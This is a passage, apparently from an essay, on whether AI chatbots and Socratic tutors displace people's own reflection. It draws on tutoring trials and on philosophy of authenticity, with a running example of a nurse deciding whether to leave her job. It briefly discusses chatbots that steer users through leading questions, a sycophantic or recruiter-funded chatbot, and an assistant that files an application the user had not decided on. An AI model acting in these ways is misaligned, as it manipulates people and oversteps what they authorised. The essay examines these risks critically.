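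Giving up sooner seems likely to carry over, because reflection often means staying with a question that has no quick answer. The same paper suggests that people who get answers in seconds start to feel that unaided work takes too long. The nurse might then spend two minutes on the question of what she wants and give up, when the useful thought would have come after ten. However, unlike someone who quits a fraction problem, someone who stops going over the same grievance may be better off.

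The "I don't know" experiments may be the most relevant, even though they were about films. "I don't know what I want yet" is often the honest answer to a question about one's life, and it is a reason to keep thinking. If the nurse always has a fluent explanation in front of her, she may stop feeling that she needs to keep thinking. In the career trial, many hesitant people likewise committed to something after the chatbot asked again.

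But people have much less reason to think a chatbot knows how they feel than to think it knows about turtles in films, so they might be less likely to adopt its answers about themselves. Researchers could test this by asking 400 people what they would most miss about their jobs, and showing half of them an AI's suggestion based on a short description of their work. If 30% of those who see no suggestion say they aren't sure, compared with 5% of those who see one, the effect extends to self-knowledge. The researchers should ask again a week later without the suggestion, to see whether the new answers last.

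Low confidence probably also leads people to hand over reflection. Maier and colleagues found that less confident people asked for more full answers to fraction problems, and one of the chatbot users described earlier said they handed over decisions when stressed. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review of research on reminders, describes the evidence as mixed on whether people who lack confidence in one area offload more in general.

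The colonoscopy results are very weak evidence about self-reflection, whichever study is right. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on trained eyes and steady attention, and another doctor can check the result. The brain recordings are also hard to apply to self-reflection, because nobody knows what pattern of connectivity good self-reflection would produce.

All of these studies also treat thinking as a way to get something else, such as a right answer or a better score next time. Reflection can be worth doing for its own sake. If one of the nurse's patients dies, she might spend an evening thinking about what he was like and whether she could have been kinder. A chatbot could write a wise and accurate paragraph on the subject in seconds, but she wasn't trying to produce one, and having it wouldn't mean she had spent the evening thinking about him. Similarly, only she can forgive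 her brother, even if a chatbot lists reasons to.

For this kind of reflection, testing her without AI a month later would miss most of what she had lost. It would be better to measure how much of the thinking she did herself that evening. She could do more of it with a chatbot, if she does most of the talking, than with a blank page she gives up on after a line.

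## Does a tutor that asks questions keep the learner thinking?

If people lose practice when an AI gives them answers, an AI that asks questions might avoid the problem. Tutoring provides the clearest tests of this idea, because teachers can give students an exam without the AI tutor.

### How a Socratic tutor works

Socratic questioning uses questions meant to lead a person to examine their own reasons instead of receiving an answer. A Socratic tutor combines these questions with hints. It has the student attempt the problem, finds where the attempt went wrong, gives the smallest hint that might help, and asks the student to explain the solution. It gives less help on later problems.

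Suppose a high-school maths student has to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If the student asks for the answer, an ordinary chatbot will usually write out the whole solution, whereas a Socratic tutor asks to see what the student has done so far.

Suppose the student takes the number in front of x and writes that the slope is 2. The tutor points out that the equation isn't in the form y = mx + c, where m is the slope, but leaves the rearranging to the student. The student finds that the slope is 2/3 and gets stuck again. The tutor asks what they need to know to write the equation of a line. The student remembers that a slope and one point are enough, and arrives at 2x − 3y + 13 = 0. The tutor confirms the answer and asks why the two lines have the same slope, to check that the student didn't just guess.

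Tutoring is scaffolding only if the tutor withdraws its help. In *Do AI tutors empower or enslave learners?*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) describe this withdrawal as gradual, with support decreasing as students become more competent. If a tutor gives equally good hints on the first problem and the fiftieth, it may never become clear whether the student still needs them.

### Two versions of GPT-4 in a Turkish school

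The problem about parallel lines comes from the high-school experiment mentioned earlier, in which students with a chatbot did better during practice but worse in the exam. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested a second chatbot, instructed to guide students rather than answer for them.

The experiment ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in Turkey, over four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had practised. Some classes, chosen at random, practised with only their books and notes. The others also had either GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, the guarded version. Both used GPT-4, a model now long out of date.

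GPT Tutor's instructions told it to ask for the student's work before helping, to give as little information as possible at first, and never to give the full solution. They also contained the correct answer and teachers' notes on likely mistakes.

**Estimated average scores**

| Help during practice | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
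| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Tutor prevented the loss. Its users scored more than twice as well as the control group during practice and about the same on the exam. The estimated effect on exam scores is fairly precise, ranging from a loss of about three percentage points to a gain of about two. By the test set out at the beginning, GPT Base replaced the students' skill. GPT Tutor partly replaced it too, since almost none of its users' large advantage in practice carried over to the exam.

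The tutor's instructions may help explain why. They let it reveal the next step to a student who was still struggling, so someone who kept saying they were stuck could get through much of a problem on hints. They also included nothing about reducing help from one problem to the next, and students then lost all of it at once in the exam.

Students overestimated how much both tutors had helped them. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better. People can also underestimate their learning. Favero and colleagues cite a study in which students in active classes learned more than students in smooth lectures but felt they had learned less, apparently because they took the effort as a sign of failure.

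The two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they taught. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers repeatedly asked it "What is the answer?", the students' most common message. So GPT Tutor may have done less harm because it made fewer mistakes, rather than because it held back answers.

Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems that GPT Base often got wrong with problems it usually got right. Its logical errors lowered students' practice scores but had no clear effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If students had been learning its faulty methods, they should have done worse on those exam problems too. The researchers conclude that students were mostly copying, which would mean that withholding answers mattered more than ensuring they were correct. Current models would solve nearly all of these problems, so a tutor without safeguards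 would mislead students less today but make copying more rewarding.

### Three field trials in 2026

Three large trials reported in 2026 tested newer tutors in ordinary teaching, with mixed results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone of Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) tested Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in Tennessee. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance and Engagement*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied a tutor built into courses at a large American public university.

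| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners | 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates in several subjects |
| Use of the tutor | Teacher-led lessons, in pairs | Optional chat during daily remedial sessions | Available within the course |
| Comparison | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial work, often with other software | Courses without the tutor |
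| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | University courses |
| Main result | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Maths scores up 0.06 to 0.08 a year | Grades down 0.37 among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers planned each lesson, wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterwards. One pupil in each pair typed while the other took notes. The pupils' accounts allowed only Gemini's Guided Learning mode, so pupils couldn't switch to a mode that would simply answer. Google classified 76% of Gemini's messages as scaffolding questions and 2% as direct solutions. It classified only 5% of the conversations as mainly attempts to get answers.

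Khanmigo also withholds answers and asks guiding questions, but pupils in Tennessee had to choose to use it. Nearly all of them tried it. After that, the median pupil wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

The pupils gained about as much as Oreopoulos and Low would have expected from the same amount of practice on Khan Academy without an AI. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, the site's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a higher estimate, an implied gain of 0.14 standard deviations for pupils who took part for a full year. But that estimate covers the whole programme, including exercises matched to each pupil's level, so it doesn't show that the chatbot helped.

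At the American university, access to the tutor reduced students' participation on the course website by 0.90 standard deviations, a much larger effect than the fall in grades. Liu and colleagues suggest that students may have used the tutor instead of other learning activities. Across all the courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, but this estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level. The estimated losses were larger for students who were the first in their family to go to university.

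### Why did the results differ?

How much pupils used the tutors could explain much of the gap between the two school trials. Pupils in Sierra Leone averaged about 15 hours of lessons with Gemini in eight weeks, and a teacher had already written the opening prompt. Pupils in Tennessee had to notice that they were confused, decide to ask and think of a question. Even after Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically in January 2026, Oreopoulos and Low detected no increase in how often pupils wrote to it.

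Low uptake can explain a small benefit, but not the fall in grades at the university. If students had ignored the tutor completely, their grades should have stayed the same. A more likely explanation is that the tutor replaced something better, such as the readings or the class discussion board. In Sierra Leone, the lesson plan determined what the tutor replaced, and every pupil still had the teacher and the discussion.

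Grades also differ from unaided exam scores. If a course gave credit for taking part online, some of the fall in grades could reflect lost participation marks rather than less learning. Tutors can also help university students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, and scores on assessments taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts the disappointing university trial with a more hopeful study by the same researcher, in which a little AI-assisted maths practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers.

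The Socratic design can't explain the whole pattern, because the tutors in Sierra Leone and Tennessee both asked questions and withheld answers. The trials also differed in subject, pupils' ages and the model used. Many pupils in Tennessee's comparison group used other practice software, while the comparison group in Sierra Leone had ordinary lessons in a country short of qualified teachers. This difference could matter because educational software tends to help most where the usual teaching is weak.

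The difference between the two school trials' results is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Sierra Leone runs from 0.03 to 0.49 standard deviations, so the true effect there could be as small as the one in Tennessee. The tutor asked questions in both trials, but neither trial included a group in which the same tutor gave answers, so the effect of the questions can't be separated from the effect of the whole programme.

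In Sierra Leone, pupils who were already good at maths gained more than weaker pupils, which suggests a limit to questioning. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a pupil one standard deviation above average, and about 0.06 for a pupil one standard deviation below. Google suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills held the weaker pupils back. It may also be that a question helps only someone who knows enough to attempt an answer.

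### Getting round the questions

Favero and colleagues found that in 26 of the 49 Swiss essays described at the beginning, students asked for AI support that left the thinking to them, such as "asking critical questions" without giving the answer.

Students often show little reasoning in their messages to such a tutor. In Tennessee, only 14.5% of pupils' messages to Khanmigo contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to its questions, and 24% were clicks on suggested prompts. Another 13% were minimal replies such as "idk" or demands for the answer. The remaining 9% were off-task, including requests for jokes and raps. One pupil told Khanmigo to give them the answer because they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in redoing it.

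The bare answers are hard to interpret. If a tutor asks for the side lengths of a rectangle, "10, 6" is a complete answer, whether the pupil thought hard or merely read two numbers off a diagram. Oreopoulos and Low say their data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Other pupils hardly use the tutor. According to LA School Report, pupils in one American tutoring programme averaged about two minutes a week with the AI in one district and five in another, instead of the two half-hour sessions they were meant to do. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo would suit a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way".

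The way students use a tutor can improve over time, though. In the Turkish experiment, students sent GPT Tutor more messages as the sessions went on, and increasingly used them to try out answers or ask for help, while GPT Base users mostly kept asking for solutions. But these students were in a supervised classroom and had no other chatbot. If a chatbot won't give a verdict to someone reflecting at home, they may just open a new conversation and ask for one there.

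### Is asking better than telling?

A trial in Chile comes closer to isolating the effect of how people use an AI, since all of the students had the same chatbot. Emails encouraging them to use it raised their reported use but not their exam results. Before the final exam, some randomly chosen students got three more emails with prompts telling the chatbot to act as an econometrics tutor, go step by step before giving a final answer, and find mistakes in the student's reasoning. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students’ AI use Improves Learning* reports that these emails raised final exam scores by 0.22 standard deviations.

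This is good evidence that people can learn more from the same chatbot if they ask for a different kind of help. But the emails also suggested asking the chatbot for practice questions, which could have improved scores without Socratic questioning. The problems a tutor sets can matter as much as the way it discusses them. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a later experiment involving Hamsa Bastani, in which every student had an AI tutor. Students who got problems chosen by an algorithm to match their progress scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam than those who worked through a fixed sequence.

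Two experiments weaken the case for withholding answers. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without an ordinary chatbot. Those with the chatbot scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test of facts and concepts, and the advantage was still there a week later. The chatbot had little effect on the quality of their essays.

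Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, studied 334 university students preparing for an exam. Some could use an AI tutor freely, while others had to read on their own first. The students with free access did better on the unaided exam. This conflicts with the earlier logic puzzle finding that people who worked alone longer before asking for a hint improved more. That finding was only a correlation, while Fischer and colleagues assigned the delay at random.

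The type of learning may account for some of the disagreement. Questions can't help someone work out a fact they don't know, so it makes sense to tell them. To learn a procedure, such as dividing fractions, they have to carry it out. If the nurse needs to know what the clinic's pension is worth, a chatbot that answered "What do you think it's worth?" would waste her time. Weighing the pension against her patients is more like a procedure.

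In a 2023 experiment, Valdemar Danry and colleagues compared asking and telling more directly. They gave 204 people short arguments about divisive social issues and asked whether the reasons supported the conclusions. One group had no help, another read an AI's explanation of why each argument was sound or flawed, and a third saw the explanation reworded as a question. For an argument that a new policy must have reduced crime because crime fell afterward, for example, the AI might tell the second group that the order of events doesn't prove the cause, and ask the third group whether it does.

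People who saw questions were better at recognising flawed arguments than people in the other two groups. The questions seem to have prompted some thinking that the explanations did not. But participants judged each argument with the question in front of them, so the experiment doesn't show that they became better at reasoning without it. The AI also had to identify the flaw before it could ask about it, and finding the flaw may be much of the difficulty.

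### Leading questions

In the best-known example of Socratic teaching, the teacher also supplies the key step. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks an uneducated boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy tries doubling the sides and finds that this makes the square four times as big. He tries another length, which also fails. Socrates then draws the diagonal and asks questions to which the boy mostly has to say yes. Socrates maintains that he has taught the boy nothing, but the boy would probably not have thought of the diagonal on his own.

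This is fairly harmless in geometry, because the diagonal is the right answer and the boy can count the triangles to check. GPT Tutor's questions also led towards an answer in its instructions, and a student could check that answer by putting the point (−2, 3) into the equation.

A chatbot's questions about the nurse's job can steer her even though there is no correct answer to steer her towards. "What's stopping you from putting yourself first?" assumes that she isn't putting herself first, that something is stopping her and, in this conversation, that putting herself first means leaving the ward. If the chatbot had said "You should put yourself first and leave", she could have disagreed. To answer the question, she has to look for obstacles, and she may never ask herself whether she wants to leave.

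This can make a leading question replace more of her judgement than plain advice would. She supplies the reasons herself, so the conclusion is likely to feel like her own, and research on the generation effect suggests that she will remember those reasons better than ones she had read. The transcript would show the chatbot only asking questions and her giving all the answers, so counting questions and answers, as Google did in Sierra Leone, couldn't reveal the problem.

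Leading questions can also change what people remember. In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash, then asked some how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and others how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. A week later, 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 7 of 50 in the "hit" group, though the film showed none. If the nurse answers "When did the ward start wearing you down?", she may likewise remember a few bad weeks as a decline, though remembering eleven years of work is very different from remembering a short film.

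Some parts of tutoring carry over to personal reflection better than others.

| What the tutor does | What makes it work in maths | With the nurse's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an attempt | The student has some relevant knowledge | Works well, since she knows far more about her life than the chatbot |
| Finds the error | A correct answer to compare with | Works for facts and contradictions, but not for what she wants |
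| Gives a small hint | A known next step | The hint is the chatbot's guess about where she should go |
| Asks for an explanation | A teacher can check the reasoning | Useful, but she may give fluent reasons that aren't the real ones |
| Withdraws help | An exam shows whether the student can manage | She can reflect alone, but no score tells her how well she did |

The closest educational example is about how students manage their own studying, which partly involves self-reflection. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring programme for disadvantaged students. The AI could not give answers and instead asked students about their strategies and got them to reflect. The paper concludes that such a design can help students regulate their learning, but attributes this to the whole programme, including its safety rules, rather than to the questions alone. A student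 can also find out fairly soon whether a new way of revising has worked.

A chatbot can sometimes find an error without knowing the answer, if two things the nurse has said don't fit together. Suppose she writes that she dreads every shift, but three days earlier she described staying an hour late because she was enjoying herself. The chatbot can ask how both can be true without any theory about what she wants. She might have exaggerated on the bad day, the evening she stayed late might have been an exception, or she might dread certain colleagues. The chatbot still chooses which two remarks to compare, but both are hers, and she can say if it has misunderstood either one.

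## Can a view reached with an AI's help still be one's own?

Suppose the nurse thinks about the two remarks the chatbot put side by side and concludes that she dreads two of her colleagues rather than nursing itself. Without the chatbot, she might never have compared the remarks. Whether the conclusion is hers depends on what makes any view a person's own.

People who worry that AI replaces self-reflection often seem to have an argument like this in mind:

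1. A view is a person's own only if she accepts it through her own assessment of the reasons for it.
2. Someone who takes an interpretation from an AI bypasses that assessment.
3. So a view that someone takes from an AI is not her own.

*The algorithmic self* raises this worry, warning that people may come to trust an algorithm's reading over their own feelings and memories. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but both are open to doubt.

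### Does owning a view require assessing the reasons for it?

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may crave a drug and also want not to act on the craving. For Frankfurt, a desire is someone's own if they want it to be the one that moves them to act. As *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) explains, they must also be satisfied with wanting this, meaning they have no deeper aversion to it.

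By this standard, the nurse's wish to leave the ward is her own if she wants to act on it and nothing deeper in her conflicts with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), accounts of this kind treat the origin of a person's attitudes as irrelevant and don't require the attitudes to be especially rational or well informed. A wish that a chatbot recently gave her could therefore be as much hers as one she has had for years. Frankfurt was writing about desires and free will, though, so applying his account to a belief such as "I've outgrown nursing" takes a further step.

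One difficulty is that a chatbot can influence a person's approval of a wish as well as the wish itself. It might suggest that she wants to leave, then add that it's healthy for her to put herself first. Both the wish and her approval of it would then come from the chatbot. Asking whether she approves of her approval doesn't solve the problem, because the chatbot could have influenced that judgment too.

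The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) points out that it is also unclear what approval means. If it means admitting that a desire is part of you, an addict can approve of a craving he hates. If it means liking the desire, many traits that are plainly a person's own, such as a short temper, would not count as theirs.

Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account in the 1970s, but added the condition that nobody had manipulated the person's reflection. He later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes his revised view, in which autonomy involves the capacity to ask whether one identifies with one's desires. On this view, the nurse need not have examined her wish to leave, as long as she was able to examine it.

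John Christman looked instead at how a desire developed. His main condition, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (2020), is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Christman added that nothing must have inhibited her reflection, which must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

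This suggests a practical test, which is to show the nurse the full transcript, the system prompt and a list of questions the chatbot could have asked but didn't. If she finds out that the clinic's recruiter paid for a chatbot that favours changing jobs, she will probably object to how she came to want the job. If she reads everything and accepts how she came to want it, the wish passes. Christman's condition therefore deals with hidden influence much better than Frankfurt's.

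But it may be too strict. A woman whose father bullied her into practising the piano might hate how it happened and still love playing at forty. Few people would say that her love of the piano isn't really hers.

Frankfurt, Dworkin and Christman all allow the nurse to own a wish without having weighed the reasons for it, so the argument's opening premise is stricter than any of their accounts. It would also imply that many ordinary attitudes are not a person's own. The nurse, for example, probably never assessed the reasons for being fond of her patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection that too much emphasis on rational appraisal makes the autonomous person "a cold, detached calculator". It also cites Sarah Buss, who argues that people sometimes express their deepest cares better when they act on a whim than when they stop to reflect.

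A weaker premise is more plausible. Perhaps a view is a person's own only if she can question it and would revise it if she found good reason to. If the nurse has always said she wants to leave because of the rota, and the ward then gives her the rota she asked for, she should at least reconsider leaving. If that doesn't occur to her, she may be repeating a conclusion that was never connected to her reasons.

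With this weaker premise, the argument no longer shows that a view someone takes from an AI is never their own. The nurse could accept a chatbot's idea without much thought and still be ready to drop it. A view she has weighed is more fully hers than one she just hasn't rejected, but the difference seems to be one of degree.

### Finding out what one wants, and deciding

If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you look at the sky rather than into your own mind. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran argued that we answer many questions about our own attitudes this way, by considering the subject and making up our minds. The nurse can answer "Do I want the clinic job?" by thinking about the job, and her answer partly settles what she wants. She could also infer what she must want from her moods and habits, but she would then be treating herself as a spectator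 would.

Moran describes a patient in psychoanalysis who accepts, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed, but when she thinks about what happened, she doesn't find that anyone betrayed her. She has learned something true about herself, but in the way she might learn it about somebody else.

Being told "You want someone to see how much you give" could leave the nurse in the same position. Even if it's true, she still has to decide whether wanting to be noticed is a good reason to change jobs. Because learning a fact about herself doesn't make the decision for her, a chatbot can be useful as a spectator. It can point out that she stayed late on nine of her last twenty shifts without taking any decision away from her.

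Some of her feelings don't depend on what she decides. If she dreads the nights because she can't sleep during the day, deliberating won't change that, and she may learn more from a sleep tracker than from introspection.

Charles Taylor thought that finding out and deciding are harder to separate. In essays collected in 1985, he argued that the way people describe a feeling can partly shape it. If the nurse stops calling her feeling "tiredness" and starts calling it "resentment", she may notice more slights, remember old ones and become angrier. Taylor still thought some descriptions were better than others, because people can also describe their feelings in ways that distort them. But if he is right, the nurse can't simply check a chatbot's word against her feeling, because accepting the word may change the feeling to fit it better.

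### When an AI writes the message

Choosing the words is part of reflecting, so people who let an AI choose them may miss a chance to find out what matters to them. Ten-Herng Lai and Alfred Archer argue this about apologies, breakup texts and flirting, in a philosophy paper that StudyFinds' *AI Flirting Tools On Dating Apps Can Weaken Emotional Skills* (2026) summarises. They draw on Talbot Brewer's idea that emotions reveal what matters to people before they have thought about it. Putting an emotion into words is one way to find out what it reveals.

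In their example, Eileen doesn't think of herself as very ambitious. Then she gets a promotion and feels proud, which may show that recognition at work matters more to her than she had realised. If a chatbot wrote the message telling her friends about the promotion, she might never wonder why she was so pleased.

Lai and Archer describe three kinds of user. Complete Outsourcers send the AI's text without asking whether it reflects what they feel, so a breakup message may thank someone for their time together when the sender mostly regrets that time. First Drafters edit the AI's draft. They can remove feelings they don't have, but the AI has already done the harder work of putting a feeling into words, and its polished wording may nudge them towards feeling what the draft describes. Reflective Engagers, who use AI to ask better questions about their feelings, do best.

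The argument is philosophical, and the earlier research it cites concerns tasks such as writing consultants' reports and opinion pieces. Someone who would otherwise have typed "sorry" and put the phone away loses very little. Lai and Archer worry mainly about people who hand such messages over to an AI several times a day.

They may also underestimate what people can learn from a bad draft. Someone who reads "I'm grateful for our time together" and crosses it out as untrue has learned that they aren't grateful.

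*The Machine Speaks* similarly allows that talking to a machine might lead to genuine self-understanding, and objects more to letting machines speak for us.

How much a text feels like one's own is a separate matter. *Rewriting the Self* cites research in which people reported less authorship of their emails when they used more of an AI's suggestions. It attributes the feeling of ownership to effort, control and familiarity. The nurse might feel that a letter is hers because she spent an hour editing it, even if she never asked herself whether it gave the true reason for her resignation.

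### Does taking an idea from an AI bypass a person's judgement?

People have always got ideas about themselves from others. A friend may tell the nurse that she talks about quitting every November, or she may recognise herself in a novel. If accepting someone else's interpretation always bypassed a person's own assessment, nobody could own an insight that began with a therapist's suggestion. This objection seems right, because the nurse can still examine an idea she hears from someone else.

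A defender of the argument could reply that a friend's idea is easier to examine than a chatbot's. The nurse knows that her friend would miss her at work, so she can discount the friend's advice to stay. An AI assistant has no comparable life of its own. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou observe in *The Intercepted Self* that it exists only in relation to the user's situation. *Owning Decisions* raises the related problem that a decision may not be fully attributable to someone who relies on a decision-making tool and can't endorse the value judgements built into it.

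These differences make a chatbot's suggestions harder to assess, but not impossible. Friends also have biases they hide or don't know about.

#### The relational self

Some philosophers think the argument starts from the wrong picture of a person. In the relational view that Schiller and colleagues describe, people form their preferences through their dealings with other people, with language and with tools, rather than beginning with a finished set of interests that outside influences then disturb. The nurse learned what a good nurse is from the nurses who trained her. If she set aside everything others had given her, she would have very little left to reflect with.

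But some influences are still worse than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, relational accounts of autonomy hold that other people can undermine someone's self-government by preventing them from developing self-respect or trust in their own judgement. A chatbot might do something similar without ever being wrong. If it gave the nurse a better explanation than her own every evening for a year, she might conclude that hers weren't worth working out. No single conversation would show this loss, but researchers could look for it by asking people, before and after months of use, how much they trust their own judgement.

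#### The extended mind

Another objection is that the AI might be part of the person who is thinking. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined a man named Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, much as another person would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does the same job as memory, so Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks.

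Clark and Chalmers gave several reasons to count the information in Otto's notebook among his beliefs. He always has the notebook with him, finds the information easily and trusts it automatically. He also wrote down each entry because he accepted it at the time, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this condition was necessary.

The nurse's diary might count as part of her mind. A chatbot's new interpretation has a much weaker claim, because she hasn't accepted it before she reads it. Even without that difference, the chatbot would count only if she trusted it automatically, and such trust is a concern behind the argument for replacement. Being part of someone's mind also doesn't guarantee authorship, since an addict may reject a craving that is in his own brain.

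### Knowing something without understanding it

The argument is strongest when someone simply takes an AI's word. Alison Hills wrote about this kind of deference between people in 2009. In one of her examples, Eleanor enjoys eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a trustworthy friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it.

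Hills accepts that Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but argues that she doesn't understand why. Someone who understands a moral claim can follow an explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can also reach the conclusion from the reasons on their own, and work out what to think about a similar case with different details.

If a chatbot tells the nurse that it isn't selfish to leave in the middle of winter, she may come to know this. But unless she understands why, she can't tell whether the answer would change if two other nurses had just resigned. The same can be true of conclusions about herself. If she accepts that she dreads the nights but doesn't understand why, she won't know whether a clinic with late evening shifts would be any better.

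Asking someone to apply a view to a new case is also a better test of whether the view is her own than asking her to defend the original conclusion, since people can fluently defend choices they never made. The test isn't perfect, because a quick thinker could work out the new case on the spot, but someone who can do that has at least begun to reason about the view for herself.

Students describe a similar gap in their coursework. In interviews reported in *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, some said they could submit a coherent essay but couldn't later explain its argument. One said, "It was like the thinking process just never happened."

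Paulina Sliwa defended moral deference in 2012, arguing that people can have good reason to rely on someone else's moral judgement, for example when their own interests might bias them. The nurse badly wants a rest, so she may be a poor judge of whether leaving would be selfish. Asking someone less biased could then be the responsible thing to do, but a sycophantic chatbot would not be less biased than she is.

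### Do people pay attention to an adviser's reasons?

Understanding depends on reasons, so it matters whether people look at an adviser's reasons or only at its verdict. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, recruited 121 people in the US and the UK and measured their values with a questionnaire. Participants then read eight everyday dilemmas that each set two values against each other, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay at home to prepare for a work presentation. The researchers assumed that people favoured the option that matched the value they had rated higher.

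Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma, and participants chose the one they would want to ask about a similar decision. The table shows the advice each would give someone who valued caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose that chatbot.

| Chatbot | Advice | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same option, same value | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care | 31% |
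| Same option, other value | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Opposite option, same value | Stay at home | You can't sustain the friendship if you overextend yourself | 40% |

The most popular chatbot used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option, and its lead over each of the others was statistically significant. This suggests that people weren't only looking for agreement. But when two chatbots recommended the same option, the one that shared the person's values wasn't clearly more popular, which it should have been if people mainly cared about the reasons.

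Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative based on something they already care about. They can't confirm this, because they left out the fourth possible chatbot, which would have recommended the opposite option for the other value. People might have liked that one just as much. The questionnaire may also have been wrong about what some participants wanted. Someone who cares a lot about friends but hates parties might have welcomed the advice to stay at home because they agreed with it.

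The preference for the opposing chatbot faded when people considered the same chatbots for new tasks, such as handling an apology. They chose no chatbot in 12% of cases when deciding which to consult, and in 38% when deciding which could act on their behalf. All these choices were hypothetical.

The experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not whether they would notice a bad reason for advice they liked. Park and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion examined its reasoning less closely. If this holds for personal advice, the nurse is least likely to check a chatbot's reasons when it gives the advice she hoped for.

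### Three ways to reach the same decision

Imagine three versions of the nurse, who all end up taking the clinic job.

In one version, a chatbot suggests that the night shifts are making her unhappy, and she disagrees because she remembers being miserable on day shifts in 2022 as well. Then she rereads her diary, finds that the ward was badly short of staff that year, and decides the chatbot was probably right. In another, she reads the same suggestion, thinks it sounds true, and applies for the clinic job that night. In the last, an AI that has read months of her messages correctly predicts that she will take the job, before she has thought about it.

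The table shows how the four accounts apply to each case.

| Question | She contests the idea, then accepts it | She accepts it unexamined | The AI predicts her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt: does she want this desire to move her? | Yes | Yes, if she has no deeper objection | Yes, if she comes to endorse the desire |
| Christman: would she resist how it developed? | Probably not, unless the chatbot had a hidden aim | Depends on how she would react to seeing the whole process | Depends on whether the prediction influenced her, and how |
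| Moran: did she make up her own mind? | Yes | Hardly, as she has mostly accepted a description of herself | Only if she goes on to deliberate |
| Hills: does she understand why? | Probably | Not yet | Not from the prediction alone |

The nurse who contested the idea has the best claim on every account to call it her own, even though it came from a chatbot. The nurse who accepted it without examining it may still make it her own later. If she works day shifts at the clinic for a month and thinks about why she feels better, she can come to understand a conclusion she first took on trust.

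The accurate prediction doesn't by itself make the choice any less the nurse's own. Her husband might have predicted the same outcome, and nobody would say that he had made the choice. The danger comes if she treats the prediction as settling the matter. Moran discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. Back at the table, the gambler can't treat his resolution as a fact that will hold him back, because it will do so only if he still stands by it. The nurse likewise can't wait to see whether she takes the job, because the prediction comes true only if she decides to take it.

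This matters more as AI assistants start to act without waiting for instructions. Schiller and colleagues worry that such systems will "intercept" people's initiatives by anticipating them. They discuss a proposal that assistants should act as users expect and avoid surprising them. An assistant that filled in the clinic's application because it predicted that the nurse would want to apply might meet that standard, even though she had not decided to apply.

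### An assistant that lets the person answer first

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2019), Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed a design that would encourage people to contest ideas, as the nurse did in the version where she reread her diary. They were responding to other proposals for using AI to make people more moral, the most extreme of which would have a machine make people's moral decisions for them. They objected that designers would disagree about which moral theory to use, that moral progress would stop, and that people would lose the ability to decide for themselves.

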